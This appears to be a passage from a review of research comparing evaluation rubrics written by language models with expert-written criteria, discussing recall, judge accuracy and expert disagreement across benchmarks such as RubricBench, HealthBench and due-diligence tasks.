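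Some of these comments would be hard to predict with any rubric. One student named the computing power needed for large datasets as a limitation. The reviewer replied that training requires these resources but later use does not, and asked whether that might be an advantage. The model predicted praise for acknowledging the limitation and scored 3. It scored 8 on a passage where its comment and the reviewer's both said that the research question was not stated explicitly. This fault recurs in student proposals, and a general criterion can describe it.

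The rubric itself looks sensible. In the printed example, refinement expanded it from five criteria to nine. The first version already had criteria against overly broad research questions, theories that the student names but doesn't explain, and methods without concrete detail. The refined version added, among other things, a criterion against literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

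The researchers didn't compare these criteria with the expert list for the course, which consists of 36 written criteria that instructors used to grade the proposals and that students also received. Several of the extracted criteria closely resemble items on that list, including the ones about research questions, theory and method. Another, to avoid marketing words such as "groundbreaking", has no clear counterpart. It is common writing advice, but the comments show that this reviewer actually applied it. It would still lower precision in a comparison with the official list.

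The extracted rubric also omits the schedule, which has four criteria in the official list. Drafts in the first release averaged 4.15 out of 5 for their schedules, so the reviewer may have had little to criticise. DSAI missed conciseness in slogans for a similar reason. Reviewers mostly comment on what went wrong, so a rubric based on their comments can omit a requirement that most students already meet.

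A larger test is now possible. Yoshida and colleagues describe collections with both natural comments and a reference rubric as rare, and leave building one to future work. Zyska and colleagues have since added 171 proposals with 4,773 comments. Instructors graded the proposals by the same 36 criteria and wrote a justification for most scores. Some graders saw a model's proposed scores first, so a researcher would need to separate their scores from the rest. Even then, the 36 criteria would be an imperfect reference, since two instructors who applied them to the same drafts agreed only weakly.

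## How firm a standard expert criteria are

Two instructors who grade the same drafts by the same 36 criteria can disagree, and experts who write their own criteria have even more room to differ. Yet measuring recall means treating one expert list as the answer key. If another expert, or the same expert a day later, would have written a different list, some of a model's apparent errors are only differences of opinion.

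### Criteria from dietitians, teachers, lay people and models

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for a model's answers in their own field. Ten lay people did the same, five who had received professional nutrition advice and five who had had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each person worked through three requests, such as one for breakfast advice or for a hint on a half-solved equation.

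The participants first read only the request and wrote criteria for about 10 minutes. They then read answers from three models and spent about 15 minutes revising their criteria and adding new ones. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went through the same two steps in August 2024 with a deliberately simple prompt.

The researchers sorted the criteria by subject. The table gives the average number of nutrition criteria per person or model, before and after seeing the answers. The totals are sums of the published averages.

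| Subject | Dietitians | Lay people | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0, then 4.2 | 5.4, then 2.4 | 10.0, then 6.4 |
| Follow-up questions to the user | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |
| All subjects | 22.4, then 25.6 | 19.2, then 14.0 | 27.2, then 23.4 |

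Before seeing any answers, only the dietitians wanted the model to ask the user questions, for instance about past diets. None of the five models proposed this at either stage. Lay people paid more attention to layout, plain language and cost. In mathematics, lay people wrote an average of only 0.4 criteria about whether the content was correct, compared with 2.8 for teachers and 8.6 for models.

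The experts' criteria were also more specific. One dietitian required cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre and protein. A model's criterion was "a detailed assessment" of the added sugars. A lenient judge would match the two, but an answer could discuss sugar at length and still recommend a cereal the dietitian would reject. Newer models, or models prompted to give thresholds, might do better.

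Some criteria on the same subject contradicted each other. One model-written criterion required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how fast a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the answer to leave the term out. Two teachers also disagreed about how to explain quadratic equations. One wrote that the explanation should not describe what the discriminant does (it shows how many real solutions there are), and the other wanted the explanation to cover its implications. No list can agree with both teachers, and a judge who matches criteria by topic would count theirs as the same.

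The groups were small. Szymanski and colleagues compared themes but did not count how many criteria any two people shared or test whose criteria lead to more reliable judgements.

### Criteria that change during grading

The dietitians wrote no criteria about clear wording, layout, giving reasons or encouragement until they had read some answers. They then each wrote an average of 7.2 such criteria, more than a quarter of their criteria at that stage. Listing "easy to understand" from the start would have lowered a model's precision against the dietitians' first lists and raised its recall against their second.

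*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) calls such changes criteria drift. In the study, nine developers used EvalGen, a tool in which GPT-4 suggests criteria and the user grades a model's answers. The answers were lists of names and other entities that a model had picked out of tweets. Five developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistake, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two developers, for example, first rejected any answer that contained an entity other than a proper noun. After seeing how often such entities appeared, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

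Developers can also word a criterion identically and still disagree about what it means. All nine had a criterion against hashtags in the answers. For one, this meant that the model should ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted the model to list Nike without the hashtag symbol.

Experts' criteria might not settle even with more time. Shankar and colleagues argue that people adapt their standards to the answers they see, so new answers can always prompt further changes. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people may overfit their criteria to a few examples. In their study, one answer began by stating that a product was a poor choice, and a dietitian then required answers to state right away whether a product was ideal. If the dietitian had seen three other answers, that criterion might never have appeared. The later list is therefore not simply a better version of the earlier one,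 and researchers who report recall should say which list they used.

### How closely two experts' lists agree

The most useful comparison would be to have two experts independently write criteria for the same task, then count the matches. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published such a figure. Suppose two experts each write 10 criteria and have 6 in common. A model that reproduced one expert's list exactly would have a recall of 60% against the other's, so that score should not be considered a failure.

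The overlap between experts would not be a strict upper limit on a model's recall, though. In this example, a list of all 14 different criteria would have 100% recall against either expert. A model trained on many experts' advice could get higher recall than any single expert just by writing a longer list.

*DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write software documentation, comes closest to the missing measurement. One maintainer per software project supplied the expert criteria. Agents generated separate rubrics by researching each task and applying general principles of technical writing, and neither side saw the other's rubrics. The generated rubrics covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, while the maintainers' rubrics covered 59.8% of the 361 generated criteria.

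A recall of 90.9% is high, but the generated rubrics had about 50% more criteria than the maintainers' rubrics, and without a second maintainer there is no human recall to compare it with. Of the 137 generated criteria that were absent from the maintainers' rubrics, 76 were routine checks that reviewers often leave implicit, so the unmatched criteria were not necessarily wrong.

Other studies measure how much experts agree when they apply a standard. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), groups of 90 and 45 physicians used the same criteria to grade the same answers to 250 clinical cases. Their agreement, measured as the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.77, ranging from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on which model wrote the answers. Vague wording may contribute to disagreement. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians tended to disagree more on criteria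 with more evaluative language, but the correlation was only 0.31 across 34 criteria.

When experts have no shared criteria, they may choose different answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports that two experts preferred the same research report in 71.4% of comparisons. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper limit for a model trained on the experts' choices. However, three experts judged each pair, and a model that learned to predict the majority's choice could match it more often than two experts agree with each other.

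None of these figures measures how much two lists of criteria overlap. Two physicians may write the same criterion but disagree about whether an answer meets it, or they may agree on every verdict but describe their reasons quite differently.

### Expert criteria that don't separate good from bad

Nearly all the examples, good and bad, may follow an expert rule, as the slogans did with the rule against exaggeration. Based on the percentages Cho and colleagues published, only about 60 of the 1,200 slogans break this rule, and about 54 of those are bad. Exaggeration is therefore a strong warning sign, but the rule can't help sort the other 95% of the slogans. A model that studied the data and left the rule out would lose recall, even though leaving it out was defensible.

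Whole expert rubrics can have the same weakness. Skalnes and colleagues tested physicians' rubrics from HealthBench on pairs of answers, one written by a physician and the other by a model trying to satisfy a rubric for an unrelated question. The physician's answer scored higher on the physicians' rubrics only about 60% of the time.

The rubrics may not be at fault, since physicians may write good answers that omit points on another physician's rubric, and the deliberately bad answers may not have been bad enough. When Skalnes and colleagues had larger models produce bad answers by this method, the scores on the expert rubrics fell by only about 10%. In either case, a higher score on an expert rubric is not a reliable sign of a better answer.

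The physicians' criteria also overlap. When the researchers edited an answer so that it no longer met one expert criterion, at least one other criterion in the same rubric changed from met to unmet in 53% of cases. Recall counts overlapping criteria separately, so a model that misses one idea can lose credit for it several times.

Scoring criteria by how well they match human ones may even reward items that don't help. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklist items that didn't improve a model's evaluations often overlapped with human-written items.

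### Criteria that people left out

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an incomplete rubric. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards any answer that mentions that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full marks as one that adds nothing irrelevant and points out that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide.

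Their method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn higher scores. Each request had its own human-written rubric, with about 10 criteria for everyday requests and 18 for science and mathematics problems, and another model checked the answers against it.

At each training step, o3-mini compared eight pairs of answers to the same request. Each pair had one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. o3-mini looked for differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new criteria, about eight per request after merging duplicates. Its instructions were to base every criterion on one of the answers rather than on its own knowledge.

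Rezaei and colleagues also show mathematically why missing criteria matter. Let $g_U$ be the average training update with the complete, true rubric and $g_R$ the update with an incomplete one. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

The square root measures how sensitive the probabilities of the model's answers are to changes in its parameters, and $\lVert w_I \rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. If two criteria with weights 3 and 2 are missing, adding the first lowers the limit on the error by 60%. The limit falls only if the added criterion belongs to the true rubric. Rewarding a criterion that experts would reject leaves the missing weight unchanged and adds a new error.

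The results, in percent, are for the version that compared the current model with the one from the previous step:

| Test | Before training | Human-written rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| Score on human criteria, everyday requests | 55.4 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
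| Score on human criteria, science and mathematics | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |

Answer length probably explains much of the main result, a gain of more than 8 points on AlpacaEval. Training on human-written rubrics alone raised the win rate by 16 points but left the length-corrected rate almost unchanged. The added criteria raised the length-corrected rate by 2.4 points.

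The scores on human criteria are better evidence that the original rubrics were incomplete. The researchers calculated them on new requests, using only human-written criteria. The added criteria raised both scores by more than 2 points, so they helped the model meet human standards that were not part of its training. Comparing pairs of answers mattered less here. When o3-mini extracted criteria from single answers, the scores were 62.9% and 40.9%.

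Still, better scores don't show that experts would endorse the added criteria. Rezaei and colleagues do not report asking experts to review them, and models graded every test except those with a fixed correct answer. A criterion can also improve training by discouraging a bad habit that no expert would think to mention, such as switching languages mid-answer. Experts might disagree about other criteria. One request was for an economical way to make a chemical in a laboratory, with its hazards, but the added criteria also rewarded advice on scaling up production, which some chemists might consider irrelevant.

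Meeting a model's criteria also doesn't always help an answer meet the experts' criteria. Skalnes and colleagues had a model edit medical answers to satisfy every criterion in a generated rubric. With rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the edited answers met a net 11% of the expert criteria that the originals had failed. Rubrics from two other models produced no clear gain. Editing an answer once is different from training on thousands of requests, but the result is a reason not to assume that experts would approve of a method's results because it succeeded elsewhere.

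### Approving a list and writing one

A simpler way to find out whether experts endorse a model's criteria is to show them the list. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, did this with criteria from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than today's. Three researchers in text generation approved each criterion, marked it for improvement or deleted it, and added any important ones that were missing:

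| Task | Approved | To improve | Deleted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple explanations | 56.5% | 8.3% | 35.2% | 0% |
| Short stories | 54.8% | 9.7% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics word problems | 25.0% | 0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Everyday instructions | 16.2% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 0.6% |

The experts were willing to delete criteria but rarely added any. For a brief description of a film genre, for example, they removed creativity and tone and added conciseness. If the criteria they kept and the ones they added make up their complete list, GPT-3.5 Turbo's recall was between 95% and 100%. Three experts working from a blank page would very likely have included more criteria that the model had missed.

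Asking experts to approve a model's list of criteria is a weaker test than comparing it with a list they wrote independently. Approval mainly checks what is already on the list. To notice an omission, experts have to think of a missing criterion while reading plausible ones. Few experts would object to a generic criterion such as "the answer is coherent", even if they would never have written it down. Comparing the model's list with an independent one avoids both problems because the experts have to come up with the criteria themselves.

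High agreement figures often come from studies that ask experts to judge existing criteria. For *PRBench* (2025), a second expert reviewed finished rubrics for legal and financial questions and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. For *TN-Eval* (2025), an experienced therapist helped develop a list of criteria for therapy notes. Five therapists then agreed well on the importance of each item, with a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Neither figure measures how many of the same criteria another expert would have written independently.

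People can also approve criteria before they know what they want. Eight of the nine developers in the EvalGen study were pleased with GPT-4's suggestions. One of them thought the suggestions covered everything they wanted, but later gave the lowest possible rating, 1 out of 7, when asked whether the resulting checks matched their grades. This was partly because the checks didn't always implement the criteria as the developers understood them.

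The participants in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a study of a scoring tool called Attune, also seldom deleted the criteria that a model had derived from the data. They added a few after reading individual cases. One participant who had a criterion for blood loss added the patient's age, which the model's list alone had not prompted, after realising that losing blood is more dangerous for children.

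One advantage of approval over independent matching is that it gives a model credit for sound criteria that the experts forgot. The maintainers in *DoGBench* finished their own rubrics before experts reviewed the generated ones, and the experts often agreed with criteria that they had not listed. A company could likewise have its art director write criteria for slogans before seeing the model's list. Otherwise, the company couldn't tell which criteria the art director would have thought of alone.

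## Model-written criteria against expert rubrics in two benchmarks of 2026

Without seeing any examples, GPT-4o recovered eight of the nine expert criteria for slogans, but those criteria came from published advice and applied to every slogan. Later tests use harder tasks, in which each request has its own expert rubric that no textbook contains. In RubricBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, models wrote criteria from the request and matched 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. In legal due diligence, lists of several hundred candidate criteria matched 88% of the experts' criteria, but the 60 candidates that a program ranked highest matched only 35%.

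### Hard pairs and rubrics written from the request alone

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each marked with the answer people preferred. The requests range from everyday chat to programming, science and safety. The researchers kept pairs that are likely to mislead a judge. In some, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has better formatting or sounds more confident. In others, the request has several requirements, or an answer reaches a correct result through faulty reasoning.

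Nine annotators with relevant expertise wrote the rubrics from the requests, without seeing the answers. Two of them worked independently on each request, and a senior reviewer merged their versions, keeping only the criteria the two agreed on. Missing a criterion that only one annotator proposed therefore doesn't lower a model's recall. Most rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

Each judge then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the experts' rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which it chose the preferred answer:

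| Judge | Experts' rubric | Own rubric | Gap between the two | No rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |

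Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had chosen misleading pairs. The gap of about 27 points also applies only to such pairs. A judge needs less help from a rubric on ordinary pairs, where the better answer often looks better too.

Five of the seven judges gained less than 5 points from rubrics they wrote themselves. CritiQ's worker model gained similarly little from criteria that GPT-4o invented. Criteria that a model writes from the request mostly repeat what the model would have considered anyway.

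People also judged less accurately with model-written criteria. On a sample of 100 pairs, two human annotators chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics but only 61% with rubrics from Gemini. Gemini scored 83% with the experts' rubrics and 54% with its own. The weakness is therefore mainly in the criteria, not in the judge's ability to apply them.

### Requirements that models miss

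Zhang and colleagues also compared the lists themselves, using their strict matching rule. They tested five published methods of writing rubrics (TICK, RocketEval, Auto-Rubric, OpenRubric and CheckEval):

| Method | Criteria per request | Recall | Share of criteria that match no expert criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
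| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval has the highest recall, but it starts from broad criteria that people selected, so its score doesn't come from the model's prior knowledge alone.

An unmatched criterion may still be sound, as the maintainers' reviews in *DoGBench* showed. Here the judges' accuracy provides separate evidence. If the unmatched criteria had been as useful as the experts' criteria, the judges should have been about as accurate with either rubric.

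One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The experts required an answer to point out that the rate was missing, ask the user for it and avoid calculating with a guessed rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead. With that rubric, the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3% to one that asked for the rate.

Any of these models would answer, if asked, that savings depend on the interest rate, but none of them wrote a criterion about it. The models that wrote nutrition criteria for Szymanski and colleagues made the same kind of omission, since only the dietitians' criteria called for answers that ask the user questions.

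In another case, a programmer wanted code that converts every possible SQL database query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. The experts required an answer to say that this is unrealistic and to state which queries it covers. The model wrote a rubric that assumed the full conversion was possible and required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned.

The omissions were worst for safety. When the experts' rubric called for a refusal, a model's rubric could instead list the harmful details the user had requested. Judges chose the preferred answer in 25% to 39% of the safety pairs when they used model-written rubrics, and in at least 89% when they used the experts' rubrics.

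Sampling more rubrics did not improve GPT-4o mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two criteria drawn at random from the experts' rubric, and 85.3% with eight.

### Several hundred candidates for due diligence

A much longer list might contain the missing criteria. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on due diligence, the review of contracts and finances before a company makes a deal. They used 16 tasks to develop their method and held back four for testing. Each of the four has 5 to 17 source documents and 58 to 73 expert criteria. One criterion requires a memo's summary to state the total contract value of $43.2 million. A model could infer from prior knowledge that a memo should state the contract value, but it has to get the figure from the documents.

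GPT-5.6 Sol produced the candidates in five ways. It proposed criteria freely in four separate runs, went through the contracts provision by provision, followed people and companies from one document to another, and checked whether the analysis reflected each stated fact. It also revised existing candidates to add missing figures and names. Removing duplicates left 336 to 478 candidates per task, with an average recall of 0.876.

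These pools draw on expert rubrics as well as the task and its documents. The researchers used expert rubrics for the 16 development tasks to help design the five processes, and their system had 119 calculation templates from those rubrics. A single request to GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same documents, is closer to a no-data baseline. Its recall averaged 0.782 over the three types of task, compared with 0.872 for the pools. The largest difference was on a governance review, where recall was 0.661 for the single request and 0.864 for the pools.

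Nobody wants to grade a memo with 400 criteria, so the researchers also ranked the candidates without using the expert list. A candidate's score was its average similarity to the five other candidates closest to it in meaning:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{c' \in N_5(c)} \cos(\phi(c), \phi(c'))$$

Here $\phi(c)$ is the embedding of candidate $c$, and $N_5(c)$ contains its five nearest neighbours. The formula gives recurring requirements high scores, on the assumption that they are important. The drawback is that several versions of one requirement all score highly, while an important requirement that came up only once ranks low.

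For comparison, a greedy program chose candidates with the expert list in hand. If $M(c)$ is the set of expert criteria that candidate $c$ matches and $U$ is the set already covered, the program always picks the candidate with the largest

$$|M(c) \setminus U|$$

which is the number of expert criteria it would add. Suppose that candidate A matches expert criteria 1, 2 and 3, B matches 2 and 3, and C matches only 4. The program picks A, then C, because B would add nothing.

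| Candidates kept | Recall, ranked without the expert list | Recall, chosen greedily with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 20 | 0.144 | 0.662 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 100 | 0.531 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

The greedy program separates two reasons for low recall, though it is useless in practice because anyone who has the expert list doesn't need a generated one. With 60 candidates, the ranked list missed 65% of the expert criteria. About 53% of all expert criteria were in the pool but left out by the ranking, and only 12% were criteria that GPT-5.6 Sol had never produced. Karkehabadi and colleagues call these 53 points the coverage-selection gap.

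### How much the gap says about the model

The figure of 0.349 measures how well the similarity formula selects criteria, not how well GPT-5.6 Sol would select them. The researchers also tried two selection methods that used a language model, one that judged candidates individually and one that chose a representative from each group of similar candidates. Both lowered the F1 of the whole set by 0.098, while discarding the 30% that the formula ranked lowest raised it by 0.066.

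However, the model seems to select criteria better when it writes a rubric in a single request. These rubrics reached a recall of about 0.78, which the ranked pool did not reach even with 200 candidates. The paper doesn't give their length, but if they had fewer than 200 criteria, the model selected better than the formula did. Asking the model to pick the best 60 candidates as a group would measure how well it selects more directly.

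The paper also gives no precision for the four test tasks, only changes in F1. On one development task, between 22% and 40% of the candidates matched an expert criterion, depending on the process that produced them. If 30% of an average pool of 390 candidates match, 117 candidates cover about 54 expert criteria, or roughly two candidates per criterion. Drawing 60 candidates at random would then give a recall of about 0.26, not far below the formula's 0.349.

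No human checked GPT-5.6 Sol's matching decisions, and some look lenient. The first 10 candidates that the greedy program chose covered 44.5% of the expert criteria, about 28 per task, or nearly three for each candidate. Either these candidates are very broad, or the experts' criteria overlap, or the judge accepted loose matches. Mistaken matches would also raise the greedy program's measured coverage, because it picks the candidates with the most matches, right or wrong.

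In a stricter test on one development task, the judge compared details as well as requirements. Recall was 0.763, and 24 of the 30 remaining misses involved a figure. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) directly measures whether rubrics for financial research include such details. Its method matched 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% of the expert criteria in three benchmarks when a match had to include the expected value. The methods it was compared with named most of the experts' criteria but left out the values, and a grader can't use a criterion such as "states the company's revenue" to catch a wrong figure.

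### Long lists and short lists

Recall was 88% in due diligence and much lower in RubricBench. Differences in method can explain this gap, since the due diligence pools had about six candidates for every expert criterion and the matching rule was probably looser. When the lists were about as long as the experts' own, recall was almost the same in the two benchmarks. RocketEval wrote 4.4 criteria per request and matched 35.4% of the experts' criteria, and the 60 highest-ranked candidates for due diligence matched 34.9%. These figures are so close partly by coincidence, because the tasks and matching rules differ.

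A long list can therefore contain most of the experts' criteria even if the model can't tell which ones matter. RubricBench is better evidence that models have this difficulty, because there the models chose their own short lists and their judgements got worse, whereas in the due diligence benchmark the short list came from a simple formula. Even when several hundred candidates give high recall, most of the work is left to the expert, who has to find the 50 or 60 that belong in the rubric.

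*SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, also reports that generated rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones, in comparisons where the models had no reference solution. It recommends using an expert's rubric as a reference, not as the only right answer, so that researchers classify each difference before counting it as an error.

### What rubrics for other requests add

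A researcher can also give the model expert rubrics for other requests. Any expert rubric shows the format and level of detail that the experts use. A rubric for a similar request may also contain criteria that the model can adapt.

*RubricRAG* compares random and similar rubrics as examples for Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. The model was given 20 examples for HealthBench and 5 for ResearchRubrics, a collection of rubrics for research reports. The table gives the F1 from graded matching. The last column gives the rank correlation between scores from the generated rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics on the same HealthBench answers.

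| Examples | HealthBench | HealthBench, hard requests | ResearchRubrics | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.514 | 0.426 |
| Random rubrics | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.466 |
| Rubrics for similar requests | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| Rubrics for similar requests, no reasoning first | 0.567 | 0.523 | 0.576 | 0.545 |

The best results come from similar rubrics, but in the last row the model also answered without reasoning first. When the model always reasoned first, random rubrics raised F1 on HealthBench by 0.027, and similar ones added only another 0.010. On ResearchRubrics, random rubrics lowered F1 slightly and similar ones raised it.

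In one HealthBench request, someone in labour at a small rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' 14 criteria reward specific help, such as advice to massage the uterus if there is heavy bleeding after the birth. But without examples, the model wrote ten criteria, mostly general ones about danger signs and urgent transfer.

It also gave negative points to five criteria that describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency. If the points were applied literally, an answer that met all ten criteria would gain 17 points and lose 17. This mistake may be common, since the physicians' own answers scored −0.04 on average under rubrics written without examples, compared with 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics and 0.40 under rubrics written after random examples. Random examples may help partly because they show the model how to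 use negative points.

### Newer models and a two-step method

Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, Qwen3.7-flash, on 230 RubricBench pairs and 255 HealthBench requests. They also tested their own method, RubricDuo, which sorts the criteria in past rubrics by underlying requirement, such as staying within a budget. For a new request, the model drafts a rubric using similar past rubrics and a list of relevant requirements. It then revises each criterion after reading past criteria for the same requirement, which may come from quite different subjects.

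For example, a user wants a hotel for two nights for at most $300, including taxes and fees. A past rubric for another hotel request checks only the price per night. A rubric for a restaurant booking is more useful because it checks that the total includes the service charge.

The table gives recall and the judge's accuracy as percentages. On HealthBench, accuracy is the share of pairs in which a physician's answer scored higher than a deliberately poor one, so ties count as failures.

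| What the model saw | RubricBench recall | RubricBench accuracy | HealthBench recall | HealthBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 40.0 | 47.1 | 15.4 | 40.0 |
| Random rubrics | 40.1 | 47.1 | 21.8 | 45.5 |
| Rubrics for similar requests | 40.8 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 47.6 |
| RubricDuo | 46.0 | 53.3 | 23.5 | 52.0 |
| Experts' rubric for the request | – | 75.1 | – | 56.1 |

On RubricBench, random examples made no difference to recall or accuracy. The judge scored 47.0% without any rubric, and criteria written from the request alone did not improve on that. RubricDuo closed 22% of the gap to the experts' rubrics. With its criteria, the judge got about 14 more of the 230 pairs right than with criteria written from the request alone.

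How RubricDuo organises past criteria seems to matter less than revising each one. When Deng and colleagues kept both steps but used an ordinary text search to find past criteria, accuracy was 53.0% instead of 53.3%.

The clearest sign that the model used the examples comes from HealthBench. Random HealthBench rubrics raised recall on that benchmark from 15.4% to 21.8%, while in a separate test random RubricBench rubrics raised it only from 15.5% to 16.3%. So the model picked up something particular to the physicians' rubrics, beyond the general form of a rubric, even when the example requests were about unrelated medical problems. This may include their length, since HealthBench rubrics have about ten criteria and RubricBench rubrics about five.

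Qwen3.8-flash, the newest of the three models that wrote rubrics, matched 53.3% of the RubricBench criteria from the request alone, compared with 34.4% for Qwen3.5-flash, though its precision was lower (28.7% compared with 36.1%). RubricDuo raised the judge's accuracy by 9.5 points with Qwen3.5-flash, by 6.3 with Qwen3.7-flash and by only 1.0 with Qwen3.8-flash, to 55.9%, which was still about 19 points below the accuracy with the experts' rubrics. Training had apparently already given the newest model most of what the older ones had to take from past rubrics.

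Higher agreement with the experts also did not always make the judge more accurate. A method that selects from a pool of general evaluation dimensions matched fewer expert criteria on RubricBench than the request alone did (36.2%), but the judge's accuracy was higher, at 50.9%. On HealthBench, the physicians' rubrics gave an accuracy of only 56.1%, close to the roughly 60% that Skalnes and colleagues found, so coming close to those rubrics is not much of an achievement.

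### Finding omissions in sample answers

Models find some missing requirements more easily in a flawed answer than in the request. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, make use of this without any past rubrics. GPT-5.1 first writes five draft rubrics. A program keeps the draft whose criteria best separate answers by a strong model, in this case GPT-5.1 itself, from answers by a weak one, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. For each criterion $c$, it calculates

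$$e(c) = P(\text{strong answer meets } c) - P(\text{weak answer meets } c)$$

GPT-5.1 then fills gaps in the chosen draft. It writes deliberately poor answers that the rubric might fail to catch, and an answer meant to satisfy every criterion. A reviewing model, which sees only the request and the answer, looks for faults and omissions, and GPT-5.1 turns these into new criteria. Finally, the program removes criteria with $e(c)$ below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could satisfy.

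The researchers scored answers from eight other models with both the generated rubrics and the expert rubrics. Averaged over four benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.359 for a single draft and 0.364 for the best of the five drafts. The correlation rose to 0.408 after one round of additions and removals and 0.428 after two, compared with 0.393 for the next best method. The largest single gain, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from the deliberately poor answers.

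On two of the benchmarks, the criteria were based on expert reasoning or answers included in the prompt, as well as on the request and model-written answers. Some criteria may also separate the strong model from the weak one only because they describe how GPT-5.1 writes.

On RubricBench, the rubrics agreed with people on 59.8% of pairs, compared with 59.3% for the next best method. These figures exclude pairs whose scores differed by 0.10 or less, so they aren't comparable with the accuracies above. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the result.

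### Expert advice from the web

Another way to find less obvious criteria is to look up published advice. Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues (2025), in *EVALAGENT*, define an implicit criterion as one that the user did not state but that is desirable and specific to the request. For a draft of an academic talk, one such criterion is that the talk should focus on big-picture questions.

Their system uses GPT-4o mini to turn the request into search queries, such as one about the key parts of an academic talk. The model rates the resulting pages for expertise and relevance, and keeps the best five for each query. It then summarises their advice, rewrites it as criteria for this request and ranks the criteria. The full version adds criteria that the model writes without searching.

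The researchers measured recall of human criteria on three collections of writing tasks:

| Source of the criteria | Average number | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 30 criteria | 30 | 0.62 |
| Web advice alone | 25 | 0.50 |
| Model alone, 60 criteria | 60 | 0.69 |
| Model alone, 30 criteria and then 30 more | 60 | 0.68 |
| Model and web advice | 55 | 0.74 |

The combined list had the highest recall even though it was slightly shorter than the model's own list of 60 criteria, so length doesn't explain its lead. The gain was largest for creative writing, where recall rose from 0.54 to 0.62. But that collection has only 12 tasks, and the combined list was longer there, with 69 criteria instead of 60.

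Human annotators gave the web criteria an average obviousness score of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.78 for the model's criteria and 0.73 for the human ones. Most of what people asked for was therefore fairly obvious, which may be why web advice had low recall by itself. The annotators also found the web criteria slightly less useful than the model's, at 2.46 out of 3 compared with 2.67.

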